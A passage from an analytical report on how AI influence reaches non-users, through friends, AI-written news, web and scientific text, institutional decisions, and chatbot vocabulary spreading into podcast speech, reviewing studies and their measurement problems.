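A study of Fijian schoolgirls found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Broadcast television reached Fiji only in the mid-1990s, and by 2007 access still varied widely, with televisions in 7.7% of pupils' homes at one rural school and 85.5% at a school near a town. *Social network media exposure and adolescent eating pathology in Fiji* (Becker, Fay and colleagues, 2011) used this variation to test whether girls were more likely to have symptoms of eating disorders if their friends and schoolmates had access to television.

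The researchers recruited 523 ethnic Fijian girls aged 15 to 20 and analysed complete answers from 503. Each girl estimated how many of her closest friends, and how many girls at her school, had a television, video or DVD player at home. The two answers were averaged on a scale from 1 ("none of them") to 4 ("all of them"). After adjusting for the girl's own viewing, body mass index, cultural orientation and other differences, the researchers found that each extra point was associated with 60% higher odds of a symptom score in the top quarter of the sample (95% confidence interval 15% to 123% higher). For a girl who would otherwise have had a 25% chance of such a score, that means a chance of about 35%.

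In the same analysis, a girl's own viewing made almost no difference. A researcher who compared only heavy viewers with light viewers might have concluded that television was harmless. That conclusion would have been wrong if television influenced girls mainly through their friends, because the light viewers were also hearing about it from them.

But the same figures could arise if television had no effect on anyone. Suppose that girls who already worry about their weight prefer friends who watch foreign programmes and like to talk about how the actresses look. These girls would report more friends with televisions and also have higher symptom scores. The survey covered each girl only once, so it cannot show whether the worry or the friendships came first.

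Becker and colleagues reply that a girl has little control over whether her schoolmates' families own a television. That is fair for schoolmates, but their measure averages schoolmates with closest friends, whom girls do choose. It also relies on what each girl believed about other homes. Girls' estimates correlated only 0.36 with actual ownership at their schools, and a girl preoccupied with television might notice more sets. Girls might also have watched at friends' houses, and the single question about their own viewing measured this direct exposure imperfectly.

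Studies of AI have the same problem. If non-users with many chatbot-using friends hold unusual views on privacy or work, for example, their friends may have persuaded them, or people with those views may be more likely to have friends who use chatbots. Random assignment avoids this problem, so the television experiment, despite its missing groups, is better evidence that influence can pass from person to person.

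### Passing an idea on again

Both television studies cover only the first listener. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) followed an idea through several generations of people, most of whom had no contact with the machine that found it.

The 1,155 participants played a puzzle in which they made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points on each. The best strategy was to accept several 50-point losses early on, because these led to links worth 400 points each. People rarely found it, since most avoid losses when they can. A machine-learning program found it after a few minutes of training.

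The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and in the other 15 all were human. Players in each later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, watched a replay of that player's moves and copied them. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. Only players in the second generation could choose a machine, and about 90% of them did.

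In 9 of the 15 populations that started with machines, some people still used the machine's strategy in the final generation. By then, the strategy had passed between humans three times, among players who had never observed a machine. In the other six, people learned it but later lost it. In the all-human populations, only one of 600 participants discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person.

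The mixed populations' scoring advantage over the all-human populations also shrank, from about 405 points in the second generation to about 229 in the final one (95% confidence interval 72 to 407). Around half of the benefit seems to have remained after three rounds of copying, although the interval is wide enough that the true share could be much higher or lower.

A view about ranked-choice voting would be harder to pass on in one important respect, because B has no score showing whether A's opinion has improved since A began using a chatbot. Players in the experiment could see who had scored highest, so they knew whom to copy. When Brinkmann and colleagues ran a computer simulation of the experiment in which learners copied a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, the machines' lasting effect disappeared. B may go by A's confidence or reputation, and these can favour a bad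 argument as easily as a good one.

The puzzle also removed most of the obstacles that an opinion meets in conversation. Learners watched every move, so no details were lost in a summary, and they earned more for playing well and for helping their own successors play well. No one had a political or social reason to avoid early losses. However, a ten-move strategy takes practice, while anyone can repeat "we should rank the candidates" after hearing it once. A slogan could well spread further than the strategy did, even if people leave out the reasons for it the first time they repeat it.

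People so rarely found the strategy unaided that its presence in the last generation showed it had come from a machine. An opinion in favour of ranked-choice voting cannot be traced to AI in this way, which is one reason researchers have instead studied words that chatbots favour.

How far an idea spreads depends on both how many people each adopter tells and how many of those people adopt it. In an example with invented figures, every adopter tells four people who do not use AI, and one in five of them adopts the idea, so each adopter produces 0.8 new adopters on average. A hundred persuaded users would convert 80 non-users, who would convert 64 more, and so on, for a total of 400 non-users. If only one listener in ten adopted the idea, the total would be about 67. Halving the acceptance rate cuts the total by five sixths because the loss recurs at every retelling. Actual totals would be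 lower because people share friends, but a modest difference in how readily listeners agree can still determine whether an idea stays among users or spreads through the panel.

### What weakens an idea on the way, and what strengthens it

Disagreement within a group is the best-documented obstacle to passing ideas on. Non-watchers in the mixed television groups moved about a quarter as far as those among fellow partisans, probably in part because they heard both sides. A panel member whose friends disagree about ranked-choice voting has similar protection, and much more of it than one whose friends have all heard the same case from the same chatbot.

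Agreement among listeners, by contrast, can make people easier to persuade. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, placed each participant in a text conversation with an AI persuader and a second AI that listened alongside them. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second AI accepted the argument and less when it did not. They were also more likely to give way at the moment when the second AI did. Because the other listener was an AI, the experiment does not measure how strongly people conform to their friends. Still, B may well be easier to persuade when everyone else in the conversation agrees.

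Who is speaking probably matters too. The ordinary persuaders who moved their listeners by 4.7 points were strangers typing into a chat window. B knows A, may rely on A's judgement on other things, and will see A again next week. This could make A more persuasive than a stranger, but it could also lead them to change the subject. The contrast between like-minded and mixed television groups fits the first possibility, but those groups differed in what people said as well as who said it.

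Distrust of AI does not protect panel members when they don't know that an argument came from AI. Many people who avoid chatbots do so because they distrust them, so B might dismiss anything that begins "ChatGPT told me". But A can leave out where the argument came from, or may have forgotten, and B then judges it as A's own.

Distrust does not reliably protect people from being persuaded, even when they know they are talking to a machine. The students in the experiment by Song and colleagues trusted the opposing chatbot least, but it still changed the most minds. Some said its reasoning was strong enough to make them reconsider. Distrust could also turn listeners against an idea, which would make the contamination negative.

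Opposite influences can cancel out in an average. Suppose chatbots tend to strengthen what their users already believe, so that users who support ranked-choice voting raise their friends' support for it by 5 points, and users who oppose it lower their friends' support by 5. If the panel contains equal numbers of each kind of friend, its average does not move and s is zero, even though conversation has changed every member's opinion. To detect this, researchers would have to look at the spread of the panel's answers and at how those answers vary with the views of members' friends.

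### How to measure the missing step

An experiment on AI could supply the comparison that the television study lacked. Researchers would recruit pairs of friends and ask one friend in each pair to talk to a chatbot about a randomly assigned topic, either ranked-choice voting or travel. Every pair would then discuss ranked-choice voting, and the researchers would measure the other friend's opinion of it before the discussion, immediately afterwards and a month later.

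Both sets of listeners talk with a friend, so the difference between their answers shows the chatbot's effect through that friend. Suppose listeners move by 5 points when their friend has discussed voting with the chatbot, and by 3 points when the friend has discussed travel with it. The chatbot then accounts for 2 of the 5 points, and the conversation between friends accounts for the other 3. Randomly varying the saturation across larger groups would show whether a second or third user adds to the effect.

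All of these pairs would discuss voting because the researchers asked them to. To turn the result into an estimate for a real panel, researchers would also need to know how often chatbot users bring up such subjects on their own. They could let other pairs talk about anything, then ask both friends whether voting had come up. If it came up in one pair out of ten and moved the listener by the same 2 points, contamination from a single conversation would average 0.2 points across all pairs. But the same friend would have many more chances to mention voting over a year of lunches.

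## Media and institutions: AI-shaped text and decisions that reach everyone

A panel member who doesn't use chatbots may hear an AI-influenced argument about voting reform from a friend who does, but only if that friend brings it up. Newspapers, schools, clinics, courts and ministries can also reach panel members who have no such friends. If a local paper prints an AI-drafted article in favour of ranked-choice voting, chatbot users and non-users in the town can read it on the same morning.

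If an AI-shaped newspaper article moves chatbot users and the comparison panel equally, the gap between them does not change. Choosing panel members who know no chatbot users would not remove this influence, because they would still read the same newspaper.

### AI text on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained writing that AI had produced or edited. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

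Detectors look for statistical patterns typical of AI writing, but they wrongly flag some human text and miss some AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimated how often human text is flagged by using pages archived before 2022, when the web held hardly any AI text. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. It caught about 72% of known AI text in English but only 36% in other languages. With the English error rates, a detector would flag about 27% of pages if the true share were 33%, since 0.33 × 0.72 + 0.67 × 0.045 ≈ 0.27. They use a statistical model to estimate the true share from the flagged share.

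The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and detector but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share of English-only pages at 33% a month later. The two studies agree about where AI text is most common.

| Type of web address | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, English only, 2026 samples |
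|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

AI pages that the detector missed explain little of the difference. If Pew's detector wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, as it did for pages from before ChatGPT, and caught 72% of AI pages, the corrected share would be only about 13%. The rest of the difference probably comes from how much of each page the detector processed and how much AI editing a page needed to count as AI-written. Pew Research Center chose its threshold to match the detector's commercial version, while Visokay and colleagues set theirs using samples of human writing. For English pages, any share from a tenth to a third is defensible, depending on the definition of AI-written.

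Old pages lower both estimates. Pew found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a date, and dated pages may not be typical.

People also don't visit all pages equally often. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most central few hundred domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central ones, such as small businesses' sites. Someone who followed links at random would spend nearly a third of their time on the most central domains. Based on the study's figures, weighting pages by this reader's time would lower the overall share of pages with AI text from 24% to between 16% and 21%.

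### Newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) checked 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. False positives can explain very little of this, because the detector flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022. The data are over a year old, and the share has probably risen since.

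Larger papers used less AI. The detector flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. This difference affects whether news shifts the panel and chatbot users equally. If panel members mostly read their local paper and chatbot users mostly read national ones, the panel will see more AI-written news than the users. AI-shaped news could then move the panel further than the users and narrow the gap between the two groups.

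At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged about 4.5% of opinion pieces as containing AI text, compared with 0.7% of other articles. Guest contributors, including politicians and executives, wrote most of the flagged pieces. An AI-assisted argument can therefore reach readers under the name of someone they already trust.

Readers rarely know that AI was involved. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. They also fact-checked 100 articles that the detector classed as AI-generated and 100 that it classed as human-written. They found at least one made-up claim in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones.

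AI text can also get into articles by reporters who don't use AI. In one article that the detector classed as human-written, Russell and colleagues found a quotation that seemed AI-generated and had probably been supplied to the reporter. Press releases are another route. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) reports that AI-modified text in corporate press releases rose sharply from early 2023, to levels above the 2% to 3% false-alarm rate.

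### Scientific papers

The highest reported share is in biomedical research. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that 89% of open-access papers showed such signs by December 2025. The estimate is based on a list of 379 words that had become more common since ChatGPT's release, not on a detector.

Suppose that, judging by the years up to 2022, a share p of papers would have contained at least one word from some chosen set, and that a share q actually did. If β is the share of papers written with AI help, and every one of those contained such a word, then

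q = (1 − β)p + β, so β = (q − p)/(1 − p).

Some AI-assisted papers will contain none of the words, so the true share must be at least this large. For example, if p is 33% and q is 50%, at least 25% of papers had AI help. Holzwarth and colleagues tried many sets of words and used the set that gave the highest reliable minimum.

The calculation assumes that people who don't use AI went on writing as before. If some of these scientists have picked up AI's vocabulary from their reading, the method counts them as AI users. Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is smaller and slower than that of direct AI editing, but it is the second-hand exposure that a study of a comparison panel needs to detect.

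*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) used a different method, and its detector found AI-generated text in a far lower share of papers, only 2.7% of 7,251 medical articles. That figure is an average over a period that began in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, while the 89% is for a single month at the end of 2025. A single AI-edited passage can also be enough for a paper to count toward the 89%.

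*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) compares two methods of estimating the LLM-generated share of computer science preprints from 2025. The methods gave 18.9% and 23.3% for ordinary papers, and 28.2% and 43.3% for review papers, which summarise a field.

AI adds content as well as wording to scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers in four large collections cited non-existent works 146,932 times in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. Few panel members read scientific papers, but their doctors and the officials who advise ministers may.

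### Parliaments and ministries

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a detector on older parliamentary texts and AI-written versions of them. When classifying whole texts, it flagged 2.1% of written statements to the British parliament in the first four months of 2026, and 6.5% of motions in the Swedish parliament's 2025–26 session. It flagged only one text from each country in the earliest period tested, before ChatGPT's release.

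When Suvanto and colleagues counted any text with at least one flagged paragraph, the shares rose to 15.5% in Britain and 9.4% in Sweden. False alarms were also more common, at 2.4% and 1.0% in the earliest period. A search for chatbot names and related terms found no text that disclosed AI use.

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran an AI-text detector on ten series of official or government-related documents from the United States and China. In early 2026, the detector attributed on average 5% of the text in the American documents and 7% in the Chinese ones to AI. It found no AI-generated text in the AI-related documents they sampled from the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules. The figure was 13% for the Chinese regulator that writes many of the country's rules on AI services. Independent evidence of the detector's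 accuracy in Chinese is limited.

Punctuation provides weaker evidence of AI-shaped text in the American Congress. According to *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), the share of members' press releases with at least one em dash in the prose rose from about 13% to 24.8% in 2025. Chatbots favour em dashes, but new staff arrived after the 2024 election and may have brought different habits. The study's data also failed one of the checks set in advance.

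### When AI advice becomes a rule

AI can influence non-users through an institution even if they never read AI-written text. Suppose an official is recommending how B's town should elect its school board. She asks a chatbot, which suggests ranked-choice voting, and she makes the case for it in her own words. The council adopts her recommendation. At the next election, B ranks the candidates, finds it easy, and comes to support the system more. A detector would find no AI text in the recommendation or on the ballot paper. Chatbot users in the town vote under the same rule, so their support may rise by as much as B's.

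Schools and clinics could pass on AI influence in the same way. A teacher might ask a chatbot for marking criteria. If the school adopted them, pupils would learn to write to meet them. A doctor might use AI to draft advice on when to keep a sick child at home. If the clinic printed it as its standard leaflet, parents would come to regard that advice as normal.

Researchers have documented some of the steps, including the use of AI in official writing. There is also evidence that AI help can change what a writer concludes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among people who relied heavily on a chatbot. However, participants with access to the chatbot chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it most.

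In a second test, Abdulhai and colleagues had language models revise student essays from 2021, so the writers did not choose how much AI to use. Even when asked only to correct the grammar, the models changed the meaning. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. In the corrected version, America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently. An official who asks AI to tidy a draft could end up recommending something slightly different without noticing.

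The best-documented institutional case is peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers. An earlier analysis found that AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for the 2026 meeting of a leading machine-learning conference. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, these reviews focused less than human-written ones on whether a paper was clear and important, and more on whether others could reproduce and scale up the work. Their scores were also about a point higher on average. Reviewers who use AI may have been more generous anyway, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

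A researcher who has never used a chatbot may still receive such reviews, and may write the next paper to suit them. This last step is plausible, but the study did not test it. Nobody appears to have traced an institutional decision from an AI suggestion to a change in the opinions of people who don't use AI.

### Has AI made news writing more uniform?

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the complexity of writing varied between texts each month. It covers Reddit stories, computer-science abstracts, and 379,583 articles from Patch, a publisher of community news. If AI makes everyone's writing more alike, this variation should shrink.

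In the news articles, variation fell sharply when ChatGPT appeared and then fell slightly further. The researchers tested whether the share of AI-flagged texts in earlier months helped predict later changes in variation. It did for Reddit and the abstracts, but not reliably for the news (p = 0.11). The researchers suggest that editing and house style may have protected news writing from some of AI's effects.

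AI may also have influenced reporters indirectly. Those who did not use it could have picked up its style from other people's writing, so variation could fall without any link to AI use in their own newsroom. The timing counts against this explanation, because AI-written text would have needed time to circulate and the drop came at ChatGPT's launch.

A long-term trend towards uniformity does not explain the drop either. Variation in the news articles had been rising slightly before the launch, unlike in the abstracts, where it had been falling for years. An editorial change is harder to rule out. If Patch had introduced a standard article template or published more short notices at about that time, variation would have fallen even without AI. The study included no other news publisher to compare with Patch.

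The lack of a link to AI use is also weak evidence. The news data end in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, but the test looked back 20 months, so many of the AI shares it used came from before the launch, when most flagged articles must have been detector errors. Researchers could learn more from newspapers that ban AI. If these newspapers' writing became more uniform as AI text spread elsewhere, and editorial changes could not explain it, indirect influence would be a much more plausible explanation.

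### What 100 AI rewritings remove

News can pass through several AI systems before anyone reads it. One might draft a press release, another turn it into an article, and a third summarise the article. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested an extreme version of this in *Lost Before Translation*. They gave a language model a 195-word news article and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times.

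The article described a city's plan to spend $4.7 million on three libraries, and the researchers tracked 26 facts and other details from it. On average 8.8 survived, and most of the loss happened within the first 20 steps. Names, places and the main sum tended to last, while supporting figures, quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear. A reader at the end of the chain would probably learn how much the city planned to spend, but might not learn that 27% of residents opposed the plan or that an earlier project had gone 40% over budget. Asking the model to write the final version for a human reader did not restore the lost details.

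In further experiments with other kinds of text, cautious and confident texts both drifted towards moderate confidence, and emotional language became flatter. Texts with several arguments kept the strong ones but lost weaker, valid ones.

People then read either an original text or one that had been through all 100 steps. Those who read the rewritten texts rated them as more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts and found them less balanced. This is likely because the rewriting had removed what might have made readers hesitate, such as an opponent's warning or an admission of doubt. Readers who see only the final version cannot tell what is missing. A panel member could therefore become more confident about a policy while knowing less about the case against it.

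Real news rarely goes through 100 rewrites, and editors may restore missing details. The instruction to share the important parts encouraged the model to leave things out. People also lose details when they retell a story, so the experiment does not show that AI is worse than a chain of human writers.

### Reach and influence

The share of AI-written text indicates AI's reach, meaning how much of what people might read comes from AI. None of these percentages measures AI's influence, which is how much that text changes what people believe or value.

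A hypothetical example shows how reach differs from influence. Suppose a panel member reads 20 newspaper articles about voting reform in a year, and 9% of them, or 1.8 articles, are AI-written. Suppose also that AI changed the argument in one third of these, or 0.6 articles, and that each such article raises the reader's support by 2 points more than a human version would have. The reader's support then rises by an extra 1.2 points over the year. If AI only corrected the spelling, the reach is the same but the influence is zero. Detectors can help estimate the share of articles that are AI-written, but not how often AI changed the argument or how much those changes affected the reader's support.

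The share of AI-written text can also understate AI's influence. The official's recommendation on voting contained no AI text, yet it changed how a whole town votes. Even where AI text is rare, as on government websites, one AI-influenced rule may matter more than thousands of AI-written pages that nobody reads.

An experiment could test whether AI-shaped news influences the non-users it reaches. A newspaper group could have reporters write articles on the same subjects with and without AI, then choose at random which towns receive which version. Researchers would ask non-users in all the towns the same questions before and after. The difference between the two sets of towns would show how AI's part in the articles changed non-users' opinions. Russell and colleagues found AI use above 15% at some newspaper owners and below 1% at others, but comparing their existing papers would be less convincing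 because they serve different towns, whose readers may already have differed in their views on voting.

Researchers first need to know whether AI changed an institution's decision. Officials could write down their intended recommendation before consulting a chatbot, and researchers could compare it with the final one. If a study randomly assigned half of its offices to use AI and the other half not to, researchers could see whether the two groups made different rules, and whether non-users living under those rules came to hold different views.

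## Language drift: AI wording in the speech of the wider population

Some words are easier to trace to AI than opinions are. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people did, so if non-users begin to say it more, the word may have reached them from AI. Researchers can be more certain of the source when they plant a made-up fact in a chatbot's answers, but "delve" has had years to spread through a whole population.

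When words that chatbots favor, such as "delve", become more common in writing, it may only mean that people are pasting in chatbot text, as many writers of articles and web pages now do. People have no time to do that in unscripted speech, so they have to come up with the words themselves.

### From a list of words to an estimate

The fullest evidence on speech comes from Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, which they enlarged considerably in a version of July 2026. They began by measuring which words ChatGPT prefers. They gave its models thousands of scientific abstracts with instructions such as "Please polish this text", then compared the originals with the results. If p is the share of texts that contain a word, the word's GPT score is

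ln(p_GPT / (1 − p_GPT)) − ln(p_human / (1 − p_human)),

averaged over several models and instructions. A score of zero means that the word is equally common in both sets of texts. "Delve" had the highest score of all. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, multiplied the odds of finding it in an abstract by about 380. At that rate, a word found in one original abstract in a thousand would appear in about 28% of the polished ones.

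Yakura and colleagues then counted words in 824,634 English-language podcast episodes published between 2017 and April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. They removed episodes that sounded scripted, using a classifier trained on human ratings of hesitations, corrections and filler words. The classifier was about 90% accurate, so some scripted talk probably remains. They used a language model to check what each word meant in context, so that mentions of Taylor Swift did not count as uses of the adjective "swift".

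To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose combined frequency had closely followed that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release. The mix consisted mainly of "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars", which have little in common with "delve" in meaning. The researchers assumed that the two frequencies would have stayed close without ChatGPT, and attributed any later gap to it.

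### The rise and fall of "delve"

The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" departed from this baseline, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
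| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| Broad sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

To test whether the 44% could be due to chance, Yakura and colleagues repeated the calculation for 100 control words, treating each as if ChatGPT favoured it. None departed from its own baseline as sharply as "delve" (p = 0.01).

The evidence is much weaker outside science and technology. A comparison panel chosen to represent the population would be more like the broad sample, where the rise was small enough that it could have been chance. The later fall is puzzling because it is clearest in the broad sample, where "delve" had hardly risen. If speakers were only giving up a word they had recently picked up, the fall should have been clearest where the rise was clearest. Many speakers may have dropped a word they had used all along, or the control words, which matched "delve" until 2022,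 may no longer have been a good comparison in 2026.

The pattern extends beyond one word. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 rose relative to their earlier trend in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. Eight fell, two of them clearly. On average, use of the 36 words grew about 7% a year relative to their controls. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, the average gain was close to zero.

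People can also use a word more often because they have something new to talk about. In the same podcasts, "gpu" and "python" became more common as interest in machine learning grew, and "pandemic" and "vaccine" became rarer. ChatGPT doesn't use any of these words especially often. "Boast" and "meticulous" are better tracers of its influence because they have no special connection with AI as a subject.

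### Picking up a chatbot's words

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change how a person speaks, which podcasts can't show. Participants played 12 rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to stick to one of two familiar synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of descriptions and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

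This effect is about as large as those found in conversations between people, so a chatbot user who has picked up a word could plausibly pass it on to a non-user. The experiment did not test whether this happens, and 96% of its participants had already used chatbots. It also measured speech only minutes after the game, and saying "mug" instead of "cup" is a smaller change than starting to say "delve".

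Yakura and colleagues explored indirect spread only in a computer simulation. In a network of 2,000 simulated speakers who copied their neighbours' words, a word favoured by a central source also spread to speakers with no link to it. But the simulation assumes that people copy one another, and a study of contamination would have to show that they do.

### Were the words rising anyway?

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, drew a more cautious conclusion from 22.1 million words of conversation on 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They took the same number of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022 and counted 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI. The combined use of these words rose by about 23%. The use of a set of their synonyms rose by about 3%, which could be due to chance.

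"Delve" rose by 47%, close to the 44% that Yakura and colleagues found, but the increase was not statistically significant. The word was used only about 30 times before 2022 and 50 times after, too few for the smaller study to confirm or contradict the larger one.

In the smaller study, Anderson and colleagues found that average use of "crucial" was 25% lower after 2022 than before. In the larger one, Yakura and colleagues found that the word's trend, relative to its control, turned upwards when ChatGPT appeared. These findings could both be correct. If use of "crucial" had been declining and the decline slowed, the first measure would show a fall and the second a rise.

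Changes in subject and speaker may explain some of the 23%. "Align" rose by 37%, perhaps because podcasters were talking more about aligning AI with human values. Episodes of the *Lex Fridman* podcast also grew longer, which raised its share of the words from about 21% before 2022 to about 31% after. Words its host and guests favour would therefore appear to have become more popular.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no counterfactual" in their study, meaning no estimate of how people would have spoken without AI. Many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and the models may have amplified that trend. Amplification is still influence, but only the additional rise counts. If a word would have gone from 10 to 12 uses per million without AI but went to 15 instead, AI's effect is 3 uses per million, not 5. The 12 corresponds to the panel's no-AI baseline,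 which nobody can observe directly.

The synthetic control estimates that missing figure. It provides stronger evidence of AI influence than a simple before-and-after comparison could, especially since the rise began at about the right time. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the control words.

### Contaminated control words

A synthetic control is in effect a comparison panel made of words. "Delve" corresponds to the exposed group, and control words such as "arc" and "dose" correspond to people who are supposed to be free of AI influence. If ChatGPT has also changed how often people say the control words, the gap between "delve" and the synthetic control again combines ChatGPT's effect on "delve" with its effect on the control words.

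If ChatGPT raised the use of "delve" by 50% and the use of the control words it is compared with by 4%, the measured rise would be 44%, since 1.50/1.04 ≈ 1.44. A true rise of only 30% would give the same result if use of the control words had fallen by 10%, since 1.30/0.90 ≈ 1.44. The podcast data alone are not enough to tell these two cases apart.

Yakura and colleagues recognise this problem and call the absence of interference the "binding assumption" of their method. They exclude the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because someone who switches from "explore" to "delve" will say "explore" less often. They also exclude words that ChatGPT strongly favours or avoids. Without these exclusions, four of the 100 control words departed from their own baselines at least as sharply as "delve" did, and the p-value rose from 0.01 to 0.05.

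Words close in meaning to "delve" are a natural comparison because they would respond to many of the same changes in subject and style, so excluding them has a drawback. But they are also the words "delve" is most likely to displace. A researcher choosing people for a panel has the same difficulty, because the non-users who most resemble chatbot users are often their friends and colleagues. Anderson and colleagues used synonyms as their baseline and found that about as many rose as fell, so there is little sign that the AI-associated words were displacing them in general.

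Unrelated words can also be a misleading control because their use may change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. "Dose" makes up a fifth of the control for "delve", and podcasters may have talked less about vaccine doses after 2022. If so, the control fell and the 44% is too high. The rise also appeared with other sets of control words, so "dose" probably doesn't account for all of it.

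Comparing many lists of ordinary words shows how much vocabulary drifts by itself. Liu (2026) made this comparison in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, using 3.8 million written answers from a network of question-and-answer sites. A list of 56 words that language models overuse rose about 14% above its earlier trend. Among 1,000 lists of equally common ordinary words, the largest rise was about 7%. Ordinary drift is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 14% rise, though it could have explained a rise of 5%.

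Yakura and colleagues argue that even if ChatGPT affected the control words, the gap still shows that words it favours became more common relative to words it does not favour. That is good evidence that ChatGPT influenced speech, but the size of the influence remains uncertain. A gap between users and a contaminated panel has the same limitation.

### When a tracer fades

By 2026, "delve" had become a poor marker of AI influence. According to *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), its use in scientific abstracts began to fall after March and April 2024, when researchers publicly identified it as a sign of AI writing. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024. Speakers may have begun to avoid the word because it made them sound like a chatbot.

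The models also changed. GPT-4o, which became free to use in May 2024, multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing in an abstract by about 40, so the switch to that model does not easily explain a fall below the baseline. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used the word less than human authors did and could have contributed to the low figures of the following winter.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, warns that a list of AI words validated for one year soon goes out of date. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) notes that well-known markers may disappear while less conspicuous ones continue to spread. In the podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their baselines after "delve" had fallen.

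AI also influences the speech of panel members who deliberately avoid its wording, such as those who stop saying "delve" because it sounds like ChatGPT. As with opinions, if some members adopt AI wording and others avoid it, the two effects can cancel out in the panel's average.

Use of AI vocabulary may also fail to rise among people who have been exposed to AI text. Liu found that it rose by about 29% on the third of Stack Exchange sites where answers were edited least, but found no rise on the third where they were edited most. People on the heavily edited sites may have used AI less, or they may have removed AI vocabulary from the answers. Liu could not tell which, because the data do not record who used a chatbot.

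### What a word reveals about the panel

The podcast studies also do not separate users from non-users. A 44% rise could mean that every speaker said "delve" 44% more often, or that half of them said it 88% more often because they used ChatGPT while the other half did not change. Second-hand exposure would be widespread in the first case and absent in the second. People who host technology podcasts are probably among the heaviest users of chatbots, so the second case is a serious possibility.

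Anderson and colleagues say that a stronger causal claim would require following individual speakers over time and recording how much AI language they encounter. A panel could supply such data. Researchers could record unscripted interviews with its members every few months and track a range of AI-favoured words, including some that have attracted little public attention. If these words became more common in the speech of members who reliably avoided chatbots, and comparable words did not, second-hand exposure would be the most likely explanation.

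A rise in AI vocabulary shows that something from AI has reached the panel, but not that the panel's opinions have changed. B could pick up "meticulous" from A and still oppose ranked-choice voting. Adopting a word requires no agreement, and the participants in the picture game adopted words without noticing, whereas B might want reasons before changing a view about elections. If A explains the chatbot's argument in plain English, B may also be persuaded without ever using a word that ChatGPT favours. The amount of AI vocabulary that reaches the panel therefore does not measure how many opinions reach it.

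### When a survey question changes its meaning

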